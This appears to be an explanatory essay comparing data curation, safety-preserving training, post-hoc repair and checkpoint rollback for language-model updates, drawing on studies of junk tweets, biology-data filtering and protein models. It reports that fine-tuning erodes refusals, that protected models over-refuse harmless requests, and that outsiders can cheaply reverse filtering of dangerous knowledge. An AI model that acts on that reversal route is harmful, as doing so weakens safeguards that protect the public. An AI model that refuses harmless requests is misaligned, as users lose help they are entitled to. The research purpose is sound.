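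A developer who removed only tweets that are both popular and short would lose almost nothing. Removing every popular tweet would also lose little, although the lost tweets might include major announcements and other posts that became popular because they were useful. Removing every short tweet would discard more than half of all posts and over a quarter of the text. Many of these posts are probably trivial, but they would also include replies, breaking news and new slang, which are some of the main reasons to train a model on tweets.

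The simple filters would probably leave much of the harm in place, because training on even a random sample of tweets raised Llama's AdvBench risk score to 83.1, compared with 68.0 for the control. The tweets' shortness is a likely cause, since length affected safety much more than popularity did.

A developer could instead keep the short, popular tweets and dilute them with longer text. When these tweets made up 20% of the training text and control tweets made up the rest, Llama did almost as well as with control tweets alone. Its ARC-Challenge score was 71.2 instead of 72.1, its AdvBench risk score was 68.6 instead of 68.0, and its RULER score was 89.7 in both cases. When the short, popular tweets made up 50% of the text, the RULER score fell to 80.0 and the risk score rose to 89.0.

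Twitter has too few long tweets for this, so a developer would have to use longer text from elsewhere, such as web pages. Xing and colleagues did not test a mixture of tweets and web pages.

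## How curation compares with repair and with returning to an earlier checkpoint

Filtering and dilution both happen before training. If harmful text might still get through, a developer can protect the model's existing abilities during training, repair the model afterwards, or return to a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved earlier in training. Developers can combine these options, each of which has drawbacks.

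| Option | What the developer needs | What the developer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Curate first | A way to recognise harmful text | Useful text that the filter removes by mistake |
| Protect during training | Examples of the abilities to keep, or limits on how far the parameters move | Some of what the new text would teach |
| Repair afterwards | Good data and more computing | Whatever the repair fails to restore |
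| Return to a checkpoint | A clean copy, and a test that reveals the harm | Everything the model has learned since |

### Going back to a clean copy

After a small update like the tweet training, the developer can easily restore the model exactly as it was by loading the old parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of Llama 3 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes.

Repeating the update with better tweets would also cost little. A rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, so three passes through 1.22 million tokens take about 1.8 × 10^17 calculations. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) assume that an H100 GPU costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its top speed. On those assumptions, the update would cost about 60 cents. A real run would probably be less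 efficient but still very cheap. The largest repair that Xing and colleagues tried needed more computing than starting again would have.

Some researchers restart from the same model in each round of training. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trains every new version from an identical base model on all the verified data collected so far. *SIGMA* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, compares this design with one in which each version starts from the previous version's parameters. Restarting prevents parameter changes from building up over many rounds, but the training data can still get worse.

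Restarting takes more computation as the data accumulates. Over ten updates of equal size, a developer who starts again each time and trains on everything so far has to process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 batches of data instead of 10. This is practical for a few small updates, but not for daily updates over several years.

If the poor data was spread through pretraining, going back can mean repeating most of the work:

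cost of going back = cost of the full training run × share of training after the last clean checkpoint

The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to pretrain. If poor text had entered only in the last tenth of that time, its developers could have returned to an earlier checkpoint and repeated less than five days of training, but they would have had to repeat all 47 if it had been there from the start.

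A developer may also have no clean checkpoint to return to, for example because another company pretrained the model and released only the finished version. And once the public can download a model, nobody can roll back every copy, according to a warning from the International AI Safety Report quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

Finally, the update may have taught the model something the developer wants to keep. Usually the developer can return to the earlier checkpoint and train on a filtered version of the same data. That fails when the useful text is also the harmful text, as when new slang appears mostly in short, viral tweets.

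How much a repair restores matters most in these situations. It mattered much less in the tweet experiment because Xing and colleagues still had the original Llama.

### Better tweets beforehand or more training afterwards

The tweet study allows a rough comparison of curation with repair. Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures of junk (short, popular tweets) and control tweets, with the same total number of tokens in each mixture. The table compares these mixtures with the best repair of the model trained only on junk. The repair scores are the baseline scores minus the reported gaps.

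| Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk tweets only | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| A fifth of the junk replaced | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| All the junk replaced | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Junk tweets only, then the best repair | 59.9 | 84.9 | 78.8 |
| Baseline | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |

Curation that replaced only a fifth of the junk raised the reasoning score by 6.9 points, while the repair raised it by 2.7. The repair did better on long documents, with a gain of 13.9 points against 8. It also lowered the AdvBench risk score by 10 points, whereas replacing a fifth of the junk didn't lower it. Replacing all the junk was better than the repair on every test, but only going back to the original model would have restored the baseline scores.

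A little curation helped more with tweets that GPT-4o-mini had rated as junk. Replacing a fifth of them fully restored the reasoning score and raised the RULER score from 86.2 to 92.9, but the risk score worsened from 84.4 to 89.8. Even with none of this junk, the risk score was 83.8, far above the baseline of 61.4. Choosing better-written tweets barely improved safety, so a developer who wanted to keep the model's refusals would have needed to repair the model or return to an earlier checkpoint.

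These mixtures also contain less junk (about 244,000 fewer tokens when a fifth is replaced), so the gains could come from the reduction in junk, from the control tweets or from both. The control tweets probably helped, because making fewer passes through the junk did little to improve the RULER score. Training a model on the smaller amount of junk alone would give a clearer answer, but Xing and colleagues did not do this. The distinction matters less to a developer choosing data for an update, since filtering out junk and replacing it with better text brings both benefits.

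Replacing a fifth of the short, popular tweets also raised the reasoning score in the other three models, by 0.3 to 3.8 points. But the risk score rose from 44.4 to 61.0 in Qwen2.5 7B and fell from 88.0 to 77.2 in Qwen2.5 0.5B. The tables give only one score for each mixture, so some of these differences may be due to chance. These three models were not repaired, so their results can't be used to compare curation with repair.

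### How long the benefits of filtering last

O'Brien and colleagues provide better evidence on whether leaving text out has a lasting effect. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed documents about a sensitive area of biology from the training data to keep the models from learning it.

Their filter first passed every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list, which cleared more than 90% of the data with almost no computation. The strictest version removed all the remaining, flagged documents, between 8% and 9% of the total. For a milder version, the researchers ran a small classifier on the flagged documents in the mid-training data and restored those it classified as harmless.

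The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed subject, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, a post with the same title, *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work, mentions a small drop on MMLU with the strictest filter. EleutherAI's researchers were surprised that removing so much text did so little harm.

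The effect of filtering also lasted longer than that of a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of the unwanted subject. A little further training on ordinary encyclopedia text undid that method, but the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the subject. Even after training on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers about it, they did worse on the subject than the unfiltered model. Filtering had less effect when the prompt contained the relevant information, because the models could still use it.

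This supports curation for text that teaches facts, since a model can't recall facts that weren't in its training data. It gives weaker support for removing text that teaches bad habits. EleutherAI notes that filtering seems to work for this kind of knowledge but not for toxicity. This is likely because a model can learn a tone or a way of answering from many sources, so removing one may not be enough.

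Filtering took a modest amount of compute, though more than the number of calculations alone suggests. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as many calculations as training the model. But the whole filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is about a seventh of what *Alignment Pretraining* needed to train a model of the same size on the same number of tokens. The classifier probably used the GPUs less efficiently than training does. A developer can also filter the data once and train several models on it, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

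### Putting back what a filter removed

A filter that removes too much does less damage if the developer can add the missing text later. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with protein language models, which learn to predict the building blocks of proteins much as other language models learn to predict words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, and the larger models declined more, but predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

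The researchers then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. This closed the gap in predicting viral proteins within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the roughly 315 billion used in pretraining. For the largest model, this training cost less than $80. A repaired model also did as well as an unfiltered one when both were trained on a further task, so the recovery wasn't superficial.

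In the 650-million-parameter model, the repair closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 in prediction error on viral proteins but slightly raised error on other proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 on the same logarithmic scale. Recovery was incomplete on some tests of how mutations affect a protein. The researchers trained only one model for each setting. Larger models needed more tokens to recover, so repairing a very large model could take much more training.

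This suggests that a developer who filters too strictly can easily correct the mistake if they have kept the removed text and know what the model is missing. That may not apply to broad skills such as reasoning, for which good data early in training seems to matter more.

The same result is bad news for anyone using a filter to keep dangerous knowledge out of a public model, because outsiders who have the data can put the knowledge back. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. That may be too low for a complete reversal, because the filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one after the training that the estimate is based on.

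The protein repair used more than 200 times as many tokens as the tweet repair, and they were the kind of data the model lacked. Its success doesn't show that the tweet-trained Llama would recover equally well, because filling a gap in knowledge is a different task from correcting a bad influence. But it is another reason to suspect that the tweet repairs were too small and too general.

### When curation only slows a decline

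Filtering worked less well against model collapse, in which models forget rarer language. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues) found that accuracy consistently fell over repeated rounds of continual pretraining when much of the data was synthetic. Realistic curation of the synthetic text only partly reduced the decline.

Filtering out bad documents can't supply a rare expression or fact that none of the remaining documents contain, so other choices may matter more. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the outcome depended on how good the first model was, how much real data remained, and how the amount of training data changed from round to round. Adding synthetic text to human text can have a very different effect from replacing the human text, so a developer using synthetic text should probably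 give keeping the human text priority over refining the filter.

### Protecting a model while it trains

Some protections are more targeted than a lower learning rate or simple replay. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested several methods for preserving a model's refusals during fine-tuning. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 GSM8K problems. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of harmful requests, although the math data contained nothing harmful.

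The most reliable method was dark experience replay. Before fine-tuning, the developer saves some harmful requests together with the scores that the safe model gives to each possible next token of its refusals. Training then has two goals:

total error = error on the new data + λ × (current scores − saved scores)²

The second term grows as the model's answers to the saved requests change, and λ sets its weight relative to learning the new task. With 250 saved requests, harmful answers fell to 0.5%. The model solved 22.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

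Dark experience replay also worked when the new data included harmful examples. When these made up 30% of the fine-tuning data, the rate was 4.8%, compared with 84.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. A related method saves no examples and only keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to that of the safe model. Its rate was 2.7% when 10% of the data was harmful, but 59.9% when 30% was. Presumably, so much of the new data was then harmful that it no longer provided a good signal for keeping the model safe.

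The protected models were also more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With dark experience replay and 10% harmful data, the model trained on mathematics refused 14.4% of these harmless requests, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the safety behavior they kept was a general tendency to refuse, as with the safety text that Lu and colleagues added before post-training.

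Training on answers saved from the undamaged model looks like a promising way to keep the tweet-trained Llama from losing safety. Choosing better-written tweets did not prevent that loss. Developers can easily save these answers before an update begins, and Alssum and colleagues found that even 50 saved requests kept the rate of harmful answers at 3.5% when 10% of the data was harmful. But they fine-tuned small added matrices, whereas Xing and colleagues changed all the parameters. The method also protects only the abilities that the saved examples cover, so protecting reasoning would require examples of reasoning. Nobody has tested whether those examples would preserve reasoning during training on junk tweets.

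*TFGN* (2026) proposes a more general way to protect models during continual pretraining without using old data. In its experiments, ordinary models that had just trained on Python began to write code partway through continuing a prose passage, and those that had just trained on Chinese switched to Chinese characters. *TFGN* reports that its method prevented this in models of up to about 9 billion parameters. This test used only six prompts, and independent researchers would need to repeat the result before a developer relied on it.

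### A rule for deciding when to curate

Since no option is always best, a developer has to compare costs. If no clean checkpoint is available, curation is worth it when

C + V < p × (R + G)

where

- C is the cost of filtering
- V is the value of the useful text that the filter removes
- p is the chance that the unfiltered data harms the model
- R is the cost of repairing it
- G is the cost of the gap that remains after repair

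This assumes that the filter prevents the harm completely. If it only makes harm less likely, p should be the reduction in that chance.

Suppose a developer wants to pretrain one model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*. At about $1.75 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by the costs in *Alignment Pretraining*, the filtering would cost about $5,000. The other values are assumptions. Say that the lost text is worth $1,000, a repair would cost $4,000, and the remaining gap would make the model worth $20,000 less. Then:

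5,000 + 1,000 < p × (4,000 + 20,000)

The developer should curate if the chance of harm is above 25%. If five models share the filtered data, filtering costs $1,000 per model and the threshold falls to about 8%. If repair left no gap, filtering would save at most $4,000, so it would not be worth $6,000 even if harm were certain.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the gap that remains after repair, which is the hardest number to estimate. Researchers can measure the gap in test points, but someone has to decide what those points are worth. A developer may undervalue lost safety in particular, because other people bear much of the harm.

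If the developer has a clean checkpoint, the cost of returning to it can replace R + G whenever that cost is lower. For the tweet update, returning costs a few dollars plus the testing, so only a very cheap filter is worth using. Removing tweets that are both short and popular is cheap enough because the collection already lists each tweet's length and likes, and it loses very little text. Having a language model rate a million tweets could easily cost more than the update.

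The comparison with returning to an earlier checkpoint only works if the developer notices the harm. If a developer unknowingly releases a damaged model, the full harm remains until someone finds the problem and either repairs the model or goes back to a clean checkpoint.

### Health checks for updated models

Xing and colleagues sensibly suggest routine "cognitive health checks" for models in use and models that developers keep updating, but they don't describe a procedure. At a minimum, a developer would run the same tests before and after each update, decide in advance how large a drop is acceptable, and keep the old model until the new one passes.

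The right reference here is the baseline, because users are worse off whether junk or ordinary further training caused a decline.

The tests need enough questions to separate a real decline from chance. For a model that answers about 75% of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,172) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a drop of more than 3.5 points is unlikely to be chance. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would make the test more sensitive. Llama's 20-point drop would have been obvious, but a decline of one point per update could go undetected at every check, so a developer should also compare each new model with a much older one.

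The tests also need to cover different abilities. After training on short, popular tweets, Qwen3 4B lost only 1.7 points on RULER, but its AdvBench risk score doubled from 23.2 to 46.4. In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), further pretraining raised the MMLU score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 46.6 to 49.1, while its results on truthfulness and toxicity got worse. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have thought this update was an improvement. Average prediction error can also be misleading. *TFGN* notes that it does not show when a model switches from prose to code, which anyone reading the output would notice.

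Some damage appears only in certain contexts or at the next stage of training, so a more thorough check would include prompts in the style of the new text and repeat the tests after a short round of ordinary training.

Health checks work best when the developer also keeps clean checkpoints. For a small update, using both takes fewer resources than intensive filtering, because the developer can discard a model that fails and return to the checkpoint. They help less in pretraining, where a partly trained model may not reason well enough to show a decline. By the time the checks can detect the harm, the last clean checkpoint may be many training steps back.

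### What developers disclose about filtering

Many developers filter their pretraining data for safety, but few give details. Maiwald and colleagues describe the practice as widespread and cite the reports on Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for public biology models. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, and ESM3-open, a protein model, both left out data on certain viruses.

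In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had published about filtering harmful content. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they removed it or how they measured success. EleutherAI suggests that companies keep this information private to protect their competitive position and avoid copyright lawsuits.

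These statements also concern harmful content, and a filter for dangerous knowledge would not remove a short, popular tweet. Readers can therefore learn little from them about whether commercial developers remove the kind of text that damaged Llama. The published filtering rules for Olmo 3 are more useful because other researchers can repeat the filtering and test its effects.
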